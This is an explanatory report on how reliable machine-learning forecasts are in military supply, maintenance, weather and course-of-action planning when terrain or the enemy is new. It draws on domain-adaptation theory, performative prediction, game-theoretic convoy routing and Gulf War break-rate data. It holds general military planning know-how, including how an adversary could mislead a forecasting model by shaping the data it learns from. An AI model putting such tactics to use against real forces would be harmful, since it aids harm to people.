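# How reliable AI forecasts are in military logistics and battlefield planning when terrain, weather or the enemy is new

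## What military forecasting and planning tools do

Military forecasting and planning tools are computer systems that estimate what a force will need, when its equipment will break down, and what weather and terrain it will face. Some also propose plans. Before they had computers, staffs made such estimates from printed tables of average consumption. Later they used statistical formulas and simulations. Many newer tools use machine learning, the branch of artificial intelligence (AI) in which a program derives its rules from past examples instead of following rules a person wrote.

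Machine learning lets a tool draw on far more data than a planning table can hold. But the tool depends on past data, and armies often fight in places and against enemies that their records do not cover. Planners need to know how reliable AI forecasts are in such wars, and how they compare with the planning table, physics model of the atmosphere or human staff the army would otherwise use.

### From a record to an order

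The Defense Logistics Agency (DLA) supplies the US armed forces with most of their consumable goods, including fuel, clothing, medical supplies and repair parts. Suppose the agency has to decide how many road wheels to buy for the Bradley, a tracked armoured troop carrier. The numbers for the wheel are made up, but the figures for the agency come from Bella (2026), *Transforming defense logistics planning*, a paper that DLA published on its website.

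Past orders are easy to mistake for past need. Bella describes an item that Army units use at a steady ten a week, but that the Army orders from the Defense Logistics Agency (DLA) once a quarter, 130 at a time. DLA therefore sees four unexplained jumps in demand a year. The Army now shares its internal consumption data for Bradley parts. In DLA's simulations, those data raised forecast accuracy by 8% for fast-moving items, but almost 80% of items showed no gain.

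The next step is to train the model, which is a formula with many adjustable numbers. The training program feeds in a past case (the number of vehicles, the amount of driving and the season), compares the model's prediction with the number of wheels that units then used, and changes the adjustable numbers slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this over thousands or millions of cases. A machine-learning model can combine many variables, such as maintenance schedules, the season and planned deployments, whereas each of DLA's five older statistical methods uses only one, such as past demand or past delivery times.

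The trained model then produces a forecast, and a useful forecast includes probabilities. For example, if the supplier needs 200 days to deliver wheels, the forecast has to cover at least that period. The model might give a 50% chance that units will need no more than 40 wheels in those 200 days, and a 90% chance that they will need no more than 55.

Turning this into a plan requires a judgement about how bad a shortage would be. Inventory theory has a standard rule for it. The planner stocks the quantity q for which

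P(demand ≤ q) = Cu / (Cu + Co),

where Cu is the cost of being one wheel short and Co is the cost of having one wheel too many. If a missing wheel, and the vehicle that stands idle for want of it, costs nine times as much as a surplus wheel, the ratio is 9/10 and the planner stocks 55. With 25 already on the shelf, the order is for 30. The whole calculation hangs on the upper end of the forecast. A model could put the middle of the range in exactly the right place and still leave vehicles standing, because it made the range too narrow.

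People can override a model's forecast before an order is placed. In March 2025 DLA changed 165,000 vendor lead times (the time from order to delivery) based on a machine-learning model, but its planners overrode the model in some cases because colleagues did not trust it. A mistake at this stage takes a long time to correct. According to Bella, 70% of the items DLA stocks have lead times of more than six months, and the agency's chief information officer, Adarryl Roberts, put the wait for some weapon parts at two to five years, as MeriTalk (2026) reported. An order for such a part may therefore depend on a forecast made before anyone knew where the war would be fought.

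Two hundred days later, units have used some number of wheels. That number should go back into the records so that planners can check the forecast and retrain the model. This feedback is incomplete. For example, a crew that takes a wheel off a wreck because the shelf is empty may not file a request, and the record then shows less demand than there was. In *NGC2 at the Tactical Edge*, Olsen (2026), the Army colonel in charge of command-and-control requirements, asks for data to flow both ways between battlefield systems and the Army's business systems, so that each keeps the other accurate.

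Checking a forecast also requires something to compare it with. DLA uses a "naïve" forecast that repeats past demand. By the agency's measure, it is 50% accurate, three percentage points better than the forecast DLA publishes, which also runs 15% too high. Older methods can therefore be easy to beat, but the comparison can be confusing because a new model might be more accurate than the published forecast and still less accurate than the naïve one.

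### What a model gets from its data

DLA's lead-time model is a random forest, a method that averages the answers of many decision trees. Each tree sorts past purchases by a series of yes-or-no questions, and its answer is an average of past cases. DLA trained the model on ten years of purchases and expects it to cut the error in lead times by 32 days. But because it averages past cases, a standard random forest cannot forecast a delivery time longer than the longest one in its records, however badly a war disrupts the supplier. Other kinds of model can produce values outside the range of their data, but the data give no assurance that those values are right.

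Sparse records are a second limit. DLA manages about five million items, and 80% of them average zero demands a year. For those four million items, any forecasting method has almost no demand history to learn from.

A model's probabilities deserve trust if they are calibrated, meaning that they match observed frequencies. For example, when a model calibrated at the 70% level gives a 70% chance that stocks will last the month, they do last in about 70 of every 100 such cases. If they last in only 50, the model is overconfident, and a planner who applies the stocking rule above will buy too little every time.

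No one can judge calibration from a single forecast, because an event with a 70% chance should fail to happen three times in ten. Checking it takes many comparable cases, and the first month of a new war offers few. A calibrated forecast can also be nearly useless. In a region where it rains on three days in ten, a forecaster who gives a 30% chance of rain every morning will be perfectly calibrated but won't help a commander tell which days are more likely to be wet.

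Some tools give no probability. Olsen gives an example of what a commander might see on a screen: "At current consumption rates, Bravo Company will need resupply in 18 hours". This estimate holds only if the next 18 hours resemble the last few. If the company makes contact with the enemy in the third hour, the estimate is out of date, and the commander can't tell from the message how far off it might be.

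### Four families of tool

Supply and maintenance forecasting tools are the largest group. Supply tools use past demand, stocks, delivery times and planned activity to produce a demand forecast, an estimate of how much of an item units will need in a given period. Maintenance tools use sensor readings, mileage and repair histories to estimate the chance that a component will fail soon. These tools would replace planning tables, simple statistics and fixed service intervals. The simple statistics are still in use. The U.S. Army's *The Predictive Turn* recommends trend analysis and moving averages to supply officers because these methods need no special software.

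Forecasting ammunition needs is a typical case. Stars and Stripes (2025) reported that the Army had developed a machine-learning model that accounts for variations in ammunition use, training schedules and the requirements of installations. The existing Total Ammunition Management Information System already calculates combat loads, collects expenditure data and prepares forecasts, and the Army did not indicate whether the new model would replace it. Training schedules and installation requirements reflect peacetime needs, so a good forecast based on them gives little indication of how much ammunition a month of heavy fighting would use.

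In weather forecasting, AI competes with a much stronger existing method, the physics-based model, which divides the atmosphere into a grid and computes in short time steps how air, heat and moisture move through it. An AI weather model doesn't solve these physical equations. Its designers train it on decades of reconstructed past weather, using pairs of atmospheric states some hours apart. In use, the model predicts the next state from the present one, then uses that prediction as the input for the following step. This takes a small fraction of the time a physics-based model needs. AI weather models still depend on physics-based models, which helped to reconstruct the past weather in their training data and usually supply their starting point.

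Terrain assessment estimates trafficability, the ability of a given piece of ground to bear a given vehicle, from soil type, moisture, slope, vegetation and the vehicle's properties. The output is usually a map that shows where the vehicle can go, or how fast. In older methods, an engineer pushes a steel cone into the soil, reads the resistance and compares it with the minimum the vehicle needs, or a program estimates soil strength from maps and recent rain. Machine learning is meant to estimate trafficability on ground that no engineer can reach, using satellite images and soil data from elsewhere.

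The last group of tools generates courses of action, the candidate plans that a staff puts before a commander. They work from the mission, the map, the supplies and the known positions of both sides, and they replace planning by officers around a table. In Federal News Network's *DoD building AI tools to predict, mitigate risks to sustainment supply chain* (2026), Lieutenant Colonel James Toomey of US Northern Command said that software can return recommendations in seconds, where a group with a spreadsheet would need days or weeks. He also expected the software to judge plans without the bias of officers who want their own plan to win. The gain in speed is plausible, but the software may still be biased, since a model trained on past records or plans can repeat any slant in them.

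Some developers also test plans against a simulated opponent. James Craven, who directs the defence company Anduril's work on an Army command system, told reporters that the software builds plans from logistics data and a commander's guidance, then runs them against simulated enemy actions to see how demand changes. This is the company's own account, which the Croatian outlet Zimo took from a Business Insider report. A simulated enemy can only take actions that its designers or its data provide for.

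Plans are harder to evaluate than forecasts. Analysts can compare a demand forecast with actual demand and a rain forecast with the actual weather, but when a commander carries out one plan, nobody learns how the rejected plans would have turned out.

The output of one family of tools can also be the input to another. For example, a rain forecast is used to estimate where the ground will be soft. Soft ground raises fuel use and closes a road, and the plan depends on both, so an error in the rain forecast can carry through to the plan.

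### When conditions leave the records behind

Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions a model learned from and the conditions in which people use it. It comes in two kinds, and the Bradley wheel can illustrate both.

Suppose the records come from training grounds with firm, fairly level tracks, and the brigade deploys to rocky hills. A kilometre over rock wears a wheel as much as before, but the vehicles now drive much farther on rock. This is input shift (technically, covariate shift), in which the situations change but the link between situation and outcome stays the same. The model may still forecast well if the records contain enough driving on rock. If they contain little or none, the new cases are out-of-distribution, meaning unlike the training data, and the forecast is an extrapolation.

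Now suppose the brigade stays where it is and the enemy begins to attack vehicles with cheap drones along a road the brigade has used for months. The mileage, season and road are the same, but the brigade loses three times as many wheels. This is relationship shift (technically, concept shift), in which the same situation leads to a different outcome. More data from before the drone attacks would not help, because they would only show how many wheels the brigade used to lose under those conditions.

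New terrain may be only an input shift, while an enemy who changes tactics causes a relationship shift. Which kind of shift new terrain causes depends on the model's inputs. If those are only mileage and season, they are the same for a thousand kilometres on rock as for a thousand on a paved road, even though the results differ. For this model, moving to rock changes the relationship between inputs and results, although the physics of the wheel stays the same.

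Designers can guard against that by recording more about the setting. The U.S. Army's *New model identifies most efficient logistics for military operations* describes the Military Logistics Network Planning System, which takes in demand data specific to a mission and its environment, so that combat in the cold and damp has different requirements from a humanitarian mission in dry heat. A planner can look up climate and terrain before a deployment, but not the enemy's next change of tactics.

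### Tools in use or on trial in late 2026

The Defense Logistics Agency (DLA) has made the most progress with supply forecasts. According to *AI to boost efficiency, optimize logistics support* (Reece, 2025), it had more than 55 AI models in various stages of production, testing and use in March 2025, so presumably fewer were in daily use. That July, the agency revived a machine-learning demand forecast from 2019. In a simulation on 50,000 items, the forecast had raised average accuracy by 3.5% and cut the dollar value of over-forecasts by $102 million.

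The Joint Sustainment Decision Tool is a prototype that is meant to forecast supply needs weeks ahead and compare ways of meeting them. The Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon's office for adopting commercial technology, gave contracts to Air Space Intelligence and Watchtower Labs, according to the unit's statement as reported in *ASI, Watchtower Labs Secure DIU AI Logistics Prototype Contracts* (Jamison, 2026). Logisticians from the Defense Logistics Agency and three military commands are taking part in the trials. The prototype period will end in March 2027 at the earliest, according to Federal News Network.

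Marine Corps Forces, Pacific, is testing Manifest, a "logistics decision engine" made by the company Tagup. It combines supply and maintenance records that planners now gather from several databases, which can take days. Tagup claims that Manifest cut purchasing costs by 25% and the amount of materiel handled by 30% in Marine medical logistics, with no loss of readiness (*Can AI help the Marines simplify sustainment in the Pacific?*, Defense One, 2026).

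The Army's Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2) is a broader system that combines data on artillery, airspace, supply and other functions in one network. Olsen wrote in January 2026 that its role in predicting supply needs was still in development. In July the Army declared the system ready to spread across the force, though the general whose division had tested it called it "functional but not optimized" in the same announcement (DVIDS, *Army leaders*). III Armored Corps began to receive a baseline version in September (DefenseScoop, *III Armored Corps receiving baseline NGC2 capabilities*, 2026). The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, found a tentative goal of equipping 11 divisions and four corps by the end of fiscal year 2032 but no estimate of total cost (Edwards, *GAO Offers Recommendations for Army's Battlefield Network Modernization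 Effort*, 2026). In October the head of the formation responsible for fielding NGC2 said the timing depends on resources (Ceder, *Timing to roll out US Army's NGC2 depends on funds, commander says*, 2026).

The Maven Smart System, made by Palantir, is mainly a tool for command and targeting. It analyses data from satellites, drones, radars and intelligence reports and marks possible targets (Reuters, in Newsmax, *Pentagon to Use Palantir AI as Core Military System*, 2026). At an event in September 2026, a senior Pentagon official said the system had more than 100,000 users, twice as many as in January (Harper, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, 2026). The Pentagon's chief AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said at the same event that the department was "not good at" integrating its supply chain data for a war of several months.

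NATO's communications agency completed the purchase of the alliance's own version of Maven in March 2025, according to NCIA's *NATO acquires AI-enabled warfighting system* (2025). A NATO release quoted by DefenseScoop listed planning among the intended uses. The system reached full operational capability on 22 June 2026, according to a NATO statement reported in Rozouvan's *Maven Smart System achieves full operating capability with NATO* (2026). That status covers requirements and security clearance for exercises and missions, but neither it nor the number of users measures how often the software is right.

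Several kinds of evidence bear on that point. Theory identifies the conditions under which a forecast must fail, but not how often they will occur in a war. Tests against old records, or against weather that a model had not seen, measure the errors, but only for events that somebody measured. Trials on real ground and experiments with staff officers allow controlled comparisons, though on a small scale and without enemy fire. Reports from units at war cover operations against a real enemy, usually without a controlled comparison. This report takes the evidence in that order, then turns to the safeguards that armies use against the likely failures.

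## Why forecasts learned from the past fail in new conditions

Let x stand for a situation, such as a vehicle's mileage, the season and the ground, and y for the outcome that followed, such as the number of road wheels the vehicle wore out. Statisticians describe how often each pair of x and y occurs with a joint distribution, which splits into two factors:

P(x, y) = P(x) × P(y | x)

P(x) is how often each situation arises, and P(y | x) is the probability of each outcome in a given situation. Input shift changes only P(x), while relationship shift changes P(y | x). A war can cause both at once. Forecasters can often use old records to correct for input shift, but they can't use them to correct for relationship shift.

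### What old records can still do

Suppose an army has records of 1,000 long drives, 900 on firm tracks and 100 on rock. A vehicle wears out two wheels per drive on firm tracks and six on rock, so the average in the records is 2.4. The army then deploys to hills where 80% of its drives are on rock. It now needs 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 6 = 5.2 wheels per drive, and a planner who relies on the old average will order less than half the wheels it needs.

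The same records can give the right answer if the analyst weights each one by

w(x) = P_new(x) / P_old(x),

which is the share of that kind of ground in the new theatre divided by its share in the records. A drive on rock then counts 0.8/0.1 = 8 times and a drive on firm ground 0.2/0.9 = 0.22 times, and the weighted average comes to 5.2. A model that already forecasts correctly for each kind of ground needs no weights. Reweighting helps when a model is too simple to fit every situation, because it makes the model fit the situations that now matter.

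Reweighting the records makes the forecasts less precise. A hundred drives on rock now carry 80% of the weight, so the 1,000 records give about as much precision as 155 equally weighted ones, by the usual formula for effective sample size (the square of the summed weights, divided by the sum of their squares). *A review of domain adaptation without target labels*, a 2019 survey, gives a general limit on how much worse a reweighted model can do than the best possible one, as long as P(y | x) stays the same. The limit depends on how much the old and new situations differ, the number of old records and the complexity of the model.

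If the records contained no drives on rock, the weight for rock would be 0.8 divided by zero, which is undefined. Chen and Xia (2025) explain in *General and Estimable Learning Bound Unifying Covariate and Concept Shifts* why no other formula can solve this problem. Where the old distribution assigns zero probability to a condition x, P(y | x) can take any value without contradicting the old data. Any forecast for rock therefore depends on an assumption about how rock resembles other ground.

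Reweighting cannot correct for relationship shift, even when records are plentiful. On the road where drones tripled the brigade's loss of wheels, the mileage and season are the same as before, so every weight equals 1 and the forecast does not change. The brigade needs outcomes from after the attacks began, or information from another source, such as an ally that has already faced the drones. A planning table would also fail here, because it too is an average of past cases. For weather, a physics-based model has an advantage over both learned forecasts and planning tables, because the laws of air movement are the same in every theatre.

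### A ceiling on the error

How wrong can a model be after a shift? Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved the best-known answer. It applies to yes-or-no forecasts, such as whether a unit will run short of fuel this week:

new error ≤ old error + d/2 + λ

(The full theorem adds a correction for limited samples, which shrinks as the number of observed situations grows.)

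The old error is the share of wrong answers under the old conditions. The distance d depends on the type of model as well as on the data. Two models of the type in use may disagree with each other more often under one set of conditions than the other, and d is twice the largest difference between those two rates that any pair can produce. Analysts can estimate a distance of this kind without any outcomes from the new war by training a classifier to tell old situations from new ones. If the classifier does no better than guessing, the distance is small. The term λ is the lowest total of old and new error that any single model of that type could achieve.

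Suppose a model gets 5% of its yes-or-no forecasts wrong in the old conditions, the measured difference between the old and new conditions (d/2) is 10%, and the best single model for both has a combined error (λ) of 4%. The model's error in the new conditions then cannot exceed the sum of the three, 19%. If d/2 were 60%, the limit would be 69%. A coin toss is wrong 50% of the time, so a limit that high would not guarantee that the model does better than guessing.

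Even a low ceiling is hard to rely on, because λ includes errors under the new conditions, which nobody can count until outcomes arrive. On the road with the drones, the situations are the same as before, so d is zero, and an analyst who compared only the situations would find no shift. But if the right answer has flipped in 30% of cases, a model that is right about one of those cases under the old conditions must be wrong about it under the new ones, so λ is at least 30%.

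Ben-David and colleagues expected the link between situation and outcome to be nearly the same in old and new conditions. That was reasonable for the uses they had in mind, such as adapting a spam filter to a new user, since people mostly agree on what is spam. In war, however, the enemy gains an advantage by changing that link.

Later work by Ben-David and others, summarised in *Limitations of Post-Hoc Feature Alignment for Robustness* (2021), showed that a model may be unable to adapt to a new situation without outcomes from it, even if the link between conditions and outcomes has not changed. This can happen even when the old and new situations are similar. It can also happen when one model would do well in both, because the old records may give no reason to pick that model over its rivals.

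Training on outcomes from the new conditions helps. Ben-David and colleagues also analysed a model that learns from both old and new cases by minimising α × (error on new cases) + (1 − α) × (error on old cases). The shift can make this combined error differ from the error on new cases by at most (1 − α)(d/2 + λ), so its effect fades as α approaches 1. But a high α makes the model depend on a small number of new cases, so chance variation among them affects it more. The best α depends on the distance d and on the size of both data sets. In the paper's experiments on classifying the sentiment of texts, intermediate values of α beat using only old data, using only new data or weighting all cases equally. Prompt reports of actual consumption in the first weeks of a war are therefore very valuable to an army.

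Researchers later refined the theorem by replacing λ with an explicit measure of relationship shift, the average difference between the old and new answers to the same situation. Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, found that this average can take any value when new situations lie outside the old range, because there is no old answer to compare with the new one.

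Their replacement uses optimal transport, a method for finding the cheapest way to turn one distribution into another. It matches new situations with old ones nearby, for example drives on rock with drives on rough gravel, and then compares the outcomes within each pair. This gives a ceiling of the form

new error ≤ old error + a × (input shift) + b × (relationship shift),

where a and b depend on how steeply the model's output and the penalty for errors can change. Unlike the 2009 theorem, it covers forecasts of quantities as well as yes-or-no answers, and analysts can estimate both shifts from samples.

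They still need outcomes from the new conditions to do so. The matching also makes the two kinds of shift harder to tell apart. If rock wears out more wheels than gravel, the difference within a matched pair counts as relationship shift, even though the physics of the wheel has not changed. Chen and Xia tested their method on enzyme data and images, so its value for supply data is unproven.

### Beyond the range of the data

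A model's forecasts for conditions outside its data depend largely on its design. Suppose an army has records of a vehicle's fuel use at temperatures from 30°C down to −5°C. In the colder part of that range, daily use rises by one litre for each degree the temperature drops, reaching 100 litres at −5°C. The army then deploys at −30°C. A random forest would forecast about 100 litres a day, the figure for the coldest days in the records.

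A neural network would probably continue the trend. Many networks consist of ReLU units, which turn negative numbers into zero and pass positive ones on unchanged. Such a network computes a function made of linear pieces. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) uses the fact that, far enough from the data in any given direction, only one of these pieces applies. If that piece follows the last part of the records, the forecast is 125 litres.

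Actual fuel use might be 200 litres, because crews leave engines running all night so they will start in the morning. The random forest and the network fit the records equally well, but the records contain nothing about frozen engines. An officer who has served in the Arctic could correct both forecasts. Weather researchers check for this kind of failure by leaving the most extreme events out of a model's training data and then testing the model on them.

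### Equal in the test, different in the field

Developers usually test a model on past cases held back from training. Two models can score equally well on this test and still give different forecasts for a new war. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training process underspecified when it can produce many different models with about the same test score. Arbitrary choices, such as the random numbers used to start training, then determine which of these models it produces.

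One of their examples is a textbook model of an epidemic. In the early weeks, infections grow at the rate β − 1/D, where β is how fast the disease spreads and D is the number of days a patient is infectious. Early case counts can be used to estimate this difference, but not β and D separately. For instance, β = 1.3 with D = 1 and β = 0.35 with D = 20 both give a growth rate of 0.3 a day, so both fit the early counts. But by the standard formula, the share of the population infectious at the peak would be 3% in the first case and 58% in the second.

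Ammunition use at the start of an offensive poses a similar problem. Consumption may rise because more guns are arriving or because each gun is firing more. The first week's figures fit both explanations, but a rise caused by arriving guns ends when the last battery is in place, while one caused by heavier firing ends when barrels wear out or crews tire.

D'Amour and colleagues also measured the effect in image recognition by training 50 copies of a classifier on the same photographs, changing only the random seed. The copies averaged 75.9% accuracy on ordinary test images, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated images, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A copy's score on ordinary images did not reliably predict its score on degraded ones, so a developer could not have used the ordinary test to pick the most robust copy.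 Copies of a larger classifier trained on much more data averaged 55.5% on the pixelated images, but their scores still varied several times as much as they did on ordinary images.

The same problem appears in much simpler models than these classifiers, which are old and were tested on photographs rather than supply records. The same researchers built 1,000 linear models that predict eye pressure from genetic markers, each with a different choice among nearly interchangeable markers. The models did about equally well on British people, but their accuracy varied far more on people of other backgrounds. A model's accuracy in one group was only weakly related to its accuracy in the other.

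Planners can train several copies of a model and compare their forecasts. Where the copies disagree, the data do not determine the answer. Agreement is weaker evidence that a forecast is reliable, because all the copies may have learned the same outdated relationship.

### Why stated confidence can stay high

Training fits a model's probabilities only to the frequencies in the old data, so the model may not become less confident when new conditions make it less accurate. It would be much safer if it did. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) point out in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* that users could then tell from calibrated probabilities when to distrust the output.

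The made-up forecast for Bradley wheels has a median of 40 and a 90th percentile of 55. If drones triple the losses, units will need more than 120 wheels half the time, but the model will still forecast a 90% chance that 55 will be enough, because none of its inputs has changed.

When the inputs do change, confidence may even rise. A typical yes-or-no classifier computes a score s and turns it into a probability with the formula

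p = 1 / (1 + e^(−s)).

A score of 2 gives 88% confidence, a score of 4 gives 98%, and a score of 10 gives more than 99.99%. Far from its training data, a ReLU network's score follows a straight line, so it usually keeps growing as the situation becomes less familiar. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) showed that such networks almost always become highly confident there.

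Two methods address this fault. Hein and colleagues added a training step that lowers the model's confidence on inputs far from the training data, with little loss of accuracy on ordinary cases. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence* gives the classifier an extra answer, "none of these", and proves that the classifier chooses it when an input is far enough from the training data. Both methods respond to unfamiliar situations, but on the road with the drones the situation looks familiar and only the outcome is new.

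A calibration test under old conditions also can't establish whether a model's probabilities will be reliable under new ones. D'Amour and colleagues compared copies of a model that detects eye disease in photographs of the retina. Two copies had almost the same calibration on the four types of camera used in training, but clearly different calibration on a fifth type. A hospital using the fifth type would have had to test both copies on its own patients to know which one's probabilities to trust.

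### When the enemy reacts to the forecast

Unlike the weather, an enemy can see where planners send convoys on the basis of a forecast and move in response. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) describes a milder civilian case, in which drivers leaving a concert all take the road that a navigation system shows as fastest and jam it. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) calls forecasts that make themselves wrong in this way self-negating, and those that bring about what they predict self-fulfilling.

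*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) began the mathematical study of forecasts that change the conditions they predict. It defines a model's performative risk as its average error on the cases that arise once people act on that model. Ordinary training assumes that the cases will be the same whichever model is used.

The usual response to a shift is to retrain the model on newer data. Perdomo and colleagues showed that if the penalty for errors is a smooth, strongly curved function, repeated retraining converges on a single model as long as the data distribution isn't too sensitive to small changes in the model's settings. The limit on this sensitivity depends on the penalty function. They call the resulting model performatively stable, meaning that it is the best model for the data its own use produces. If the sensitivity exceeds the limit, retraining may never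 converge.

One of their examples can be adapted to convoy ambushes. A model predicts the probability of an attack on a road. If the prediction is below 50%, convoys use the road and the enemy attacks every one of them. If it is 50% or more, convoys stay away and so does the enemy. If the model starts at 0%, convoys use the road and are ambushed. Retraining on those ambushes gives a prediction of 100%, so convoys avoid the road and the attacks stop. Retraining on the weeks without attacks gives 0% again, and the cycle repeats indefinitely. The forecast with the smallest squared error is 50%, which gives the commander no information about whether the enemy will attack.

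*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) qualifies this by proving that a broad class of learning methods does converge to stability. These methods update the model as they go, and their average loss ends up no worse than that of the best fixed model in hindsight. In the ambush example no single forecast is stable, so a stable solution would presumably have to be a mixture, with the forecast varying from trip to trip.

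A stable model can still perform badly. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives an example in which retraining settles on the model with the highest performative risk. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows that a model can influence outcomes and still make forecasts that no efficient test can distinguish from the truth, and raises the question of whether such a model is worth having. If a brigade has only one road and the enemy ambushes every convoy on it, a model that always forecasts an ambush would be perfectly accurate and stable, but the brigade would still lose its trucks.

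A commander would prefer the model with the lowest performative risk, but Kehrenberg and colleagues explain why it is hard to find. Analysts can check that a model is stable from the data its use produces, but to show that it is the best they must know how the world would react to every alternative. An army could learn this only by trying different policies on the enemy, and it would lose convoys doing so. The basic theory also assumes that the same model always provokes the same reaction, which is not true of an enemy that remembers and learns.

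### Two routes and one ambush

Game theory lets a commander plan without predicting the enemy's reaction. Suppose route A takes two hours and route B takes three. An ambush adds ten hours, and the enemy can cover only one route at a time.

| | Enemy covers A | Enemy covers B |
|---|---|---|
| Convoy takes A | 12 hours | 2 hours |
| Convoy takes B | 3 hours | 13 hours |

According to the records, the enemy covered route A on 20% of days and route B on the other 80%. At those rates, the expected trip time is 0.2 × 12 + 0.8 × 2 = 4 hours on A and 11 hours on B, so a model that learned from the records would recommend A every time. Once the enemy notices, it moves to A and every trip takes 12 hours. If the planners retrain the model and switch to B, the enemy can follow, and trips then take 13 hours.

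Now suppose the convoy commander tosses a coin before each trip to choose between routes A and B. The expected time is 0.5 × 12 + 0.5 × 3 = 7.5 hours if the enemy covers A, and 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 13 = 7.5 hours if it covers B. The enemy can't raise this average by changing which route it covers, as long as it doesn't learn the result of the toss in advance. No other split does as well. If the convoy took A 60% of the time, the enemy could raise the average to 8.4 hours by covering A, and at 40% it could raise it to 8.6 by covering B.

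Game theorists call this a mixed strategy in a zero-sum game, a contest in which one side's loss is the other's gain. The coin toss does not use past ambush frequencies, which are the numbers the enemy can most easily change. It is also robust to errors in the other numbers. If an ambush added 20 hours instead of 10, the best split would still be half and half, with an expected total of 12.5 hours. In a larger road network, where ambushes do more damage on some roads than on others, the best mix would depend on estimates of that damage, which a model could help produce.

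Smith (2024) argued for such mixtures in *Contested Logistics*, an article in the Army's logistics journal. Standard software finds the most efficient route through a network, but an enemy with the same information can find it too. Smith, who teaches operations research at Army Sustainment University, cautions that game theory assumes rational opponents. That assumption matters less in the example, because an irrational enemy could not raise the expected time above 7.5 hours either, although the convoy might miss the chance to exploit its mistakes. A wrong entry in the table would be more serious. If the enemy had enough troops to cover both routes, the coin toss would average 12.5 hours and always taking A would take 12.

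### Randomised logistics and its price

General Randall Reed, the head of US Transportation Command, has called for something similar on a much larger scale. His command moves troops and supplies around the world, and DefenseScoop reported in June 2026 that it already used AI to generate logistics options. In September, Reed told a conference that the military should move from "vulnerable, predictable routing to sustainable, randomized push logistics" (DefenseScoop, *AI to help make logistics less predictable and vulnerable to adversaries*, 2026). He argued that supply chains built for precise, just-in-time delivery had become a "self-induced vulnerability" because an enemy can use AI to analyse their regular patterns.

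Random routes make an army less dependent on forecasts of the enemy. Push logistics, which means sending supplies forward before units ask for them, makes it more dependent on forecasts of demand, because a wrong estimate goes uncorrected for longer. Reed wants AI to help by randomising routes and predicting demand, but this is an aim, and he offers no test results.

Reed also warned that enemies may manipulate algorithms and lead logisticians into "catastrophic decisions based on hallucinated intelligence". In the two-route example, an enemy could manipulate the planners' model without breaking into a computer or falsifying any records. It could cover B for several weeks, let the convoys on A through and wait for the model to learn that A is safe. The 20% in the records would then lure convoys onto A.

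The other obstacles Reed listed include scarce data and flawed synthetic data, meaning artificial records that a simulation produces. Smith explains that a model trained on synthetic data may amplify any bias in the simulation. Simulated records can fill gaps in P(x) with drives on rock or in extreme cold, but the simulation's designers set P(y | x) themselves, so the simulated enemy behaves only as they imagined.

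Randomising does worse than following the forecast if the enemy keeps to its old pattern. Tossing a coin then averages 7.5 hours, while always taking A averages 4. Let r be the probability that the enemy has moved to A for good, and suppose that otherwise it keeps to its old pattern. Always taking A then averages 4 + 8r hours, which is more than 7.5 once r exceeds about 44%. Below that, the commander does better on average by following the forecast.

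Theory gives the 44% but not r, which depends on how closely this enemy watches the roads and how freely it can move its troops. Similarly, the error bound limits the error for a given λ but doesn't show how often λ is large in war. Both r and the frequency of large λ have to be estimated from past campaigns, trials and intelligence.

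## Supply and maintenance forecasts checked against records

After Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, the US Air Force moved fighters to Saudi Arabia with kits of spare parts. Planners had chosen the parts by extrapolating from peacetime flying. They used statistical formulas rather than AI, but a machine-learning model would also have had to extrapolate from records of training flights at home.

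In *United States Air Force Fighter Support in Operation Desert Storm*, a study for the research institute RAND, Pyles and Shulman (1995) checked how accurate those forecasts had been. They compared ten types of combat aircraft in the war zone with aircraft of the same types that stayed at home, using monthly maintenance figures from August 1990 to February 1991. These figures cover both the build-up (Operation Desert Shield) and the war (Operation Desert Storm).

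The main measure is the break rate. After each flight, or sortie, the crew rated the aircraft Code 1 if it was ready to fly again, Code 2 if it had a fault that could wait, and Code 3 if it needed repair before the next mission. The break rate is the share of sorties that ended in Code 3.

### Break rates in the Gulf War

In the 1980s, planners prepared mainly for a war between NATO and the Warsaw Pact and assumed that any other war would need less. Their models also assumed that demand for repairs and parts grows in proportion to flying. Other analysts noticed that demand rises more slowly than flying during exercises and expected fewer breaks per sortie in wartime. Neither theory held for most aircraft. In eight of the ten types, the break rate during the war was about twice the rate for aircraft at home during the build-up.

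Break rates also changed at different times for different aircraft types. As soon as the F-15C, an air-to-air fighter, arrived, it broke two to three times as often as F-15Cs at home. It was flying patrols near the Kuwaiti border that used almost every system on board, and its pilots had good reason to report any fault. The F-16C, used mostly to attack ground targets, at first broke less often than at home, because Saudi sensitivities ruled out low flying and practice bombing and crews left much of its equipment unused. Its break rate rose sharply in October, when combat training began, and peaked at the start of the war.

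In six of the seven months, the EF-111A, which jams enemy radar, had a lower break rate in the theatre than at home. Pyles and Shulman think this may be because crews failed to notice faults. Crews could not test their jammers there without exposing what the United States knew about Iraqi defences. After the first few days of the war, Iraq used its air defences so little that crews seldom learned whether the jamming worked. When a specialist squadron tested 13 of the aircraft, reported breaks rose for a while. A model trained on these records would predict how many faults crews report, which is probably fewer than the aircraft have.

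Tactics changed which parts the aircraft needed. In peacetime, F-111 crews trained to fly low using terrain-following equipment, which often broke. Over Iraq they flew higher, so demand for those parts fell. The F-111E's overall break rate stayed close to its rate at home, but the F-111F's rose, although it had also stopped flying low. Pyles and Shulman ask which of these two results a planner should use to forecast the next war.

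Bombs posed a similar problem. F-111F crews had mostly dropped 2,000-pound laser-guided bombs on large fixed targets. Then they found that 500-pound ones could destroy individual tanks, and their base urgently needed a type it had hardly used before.

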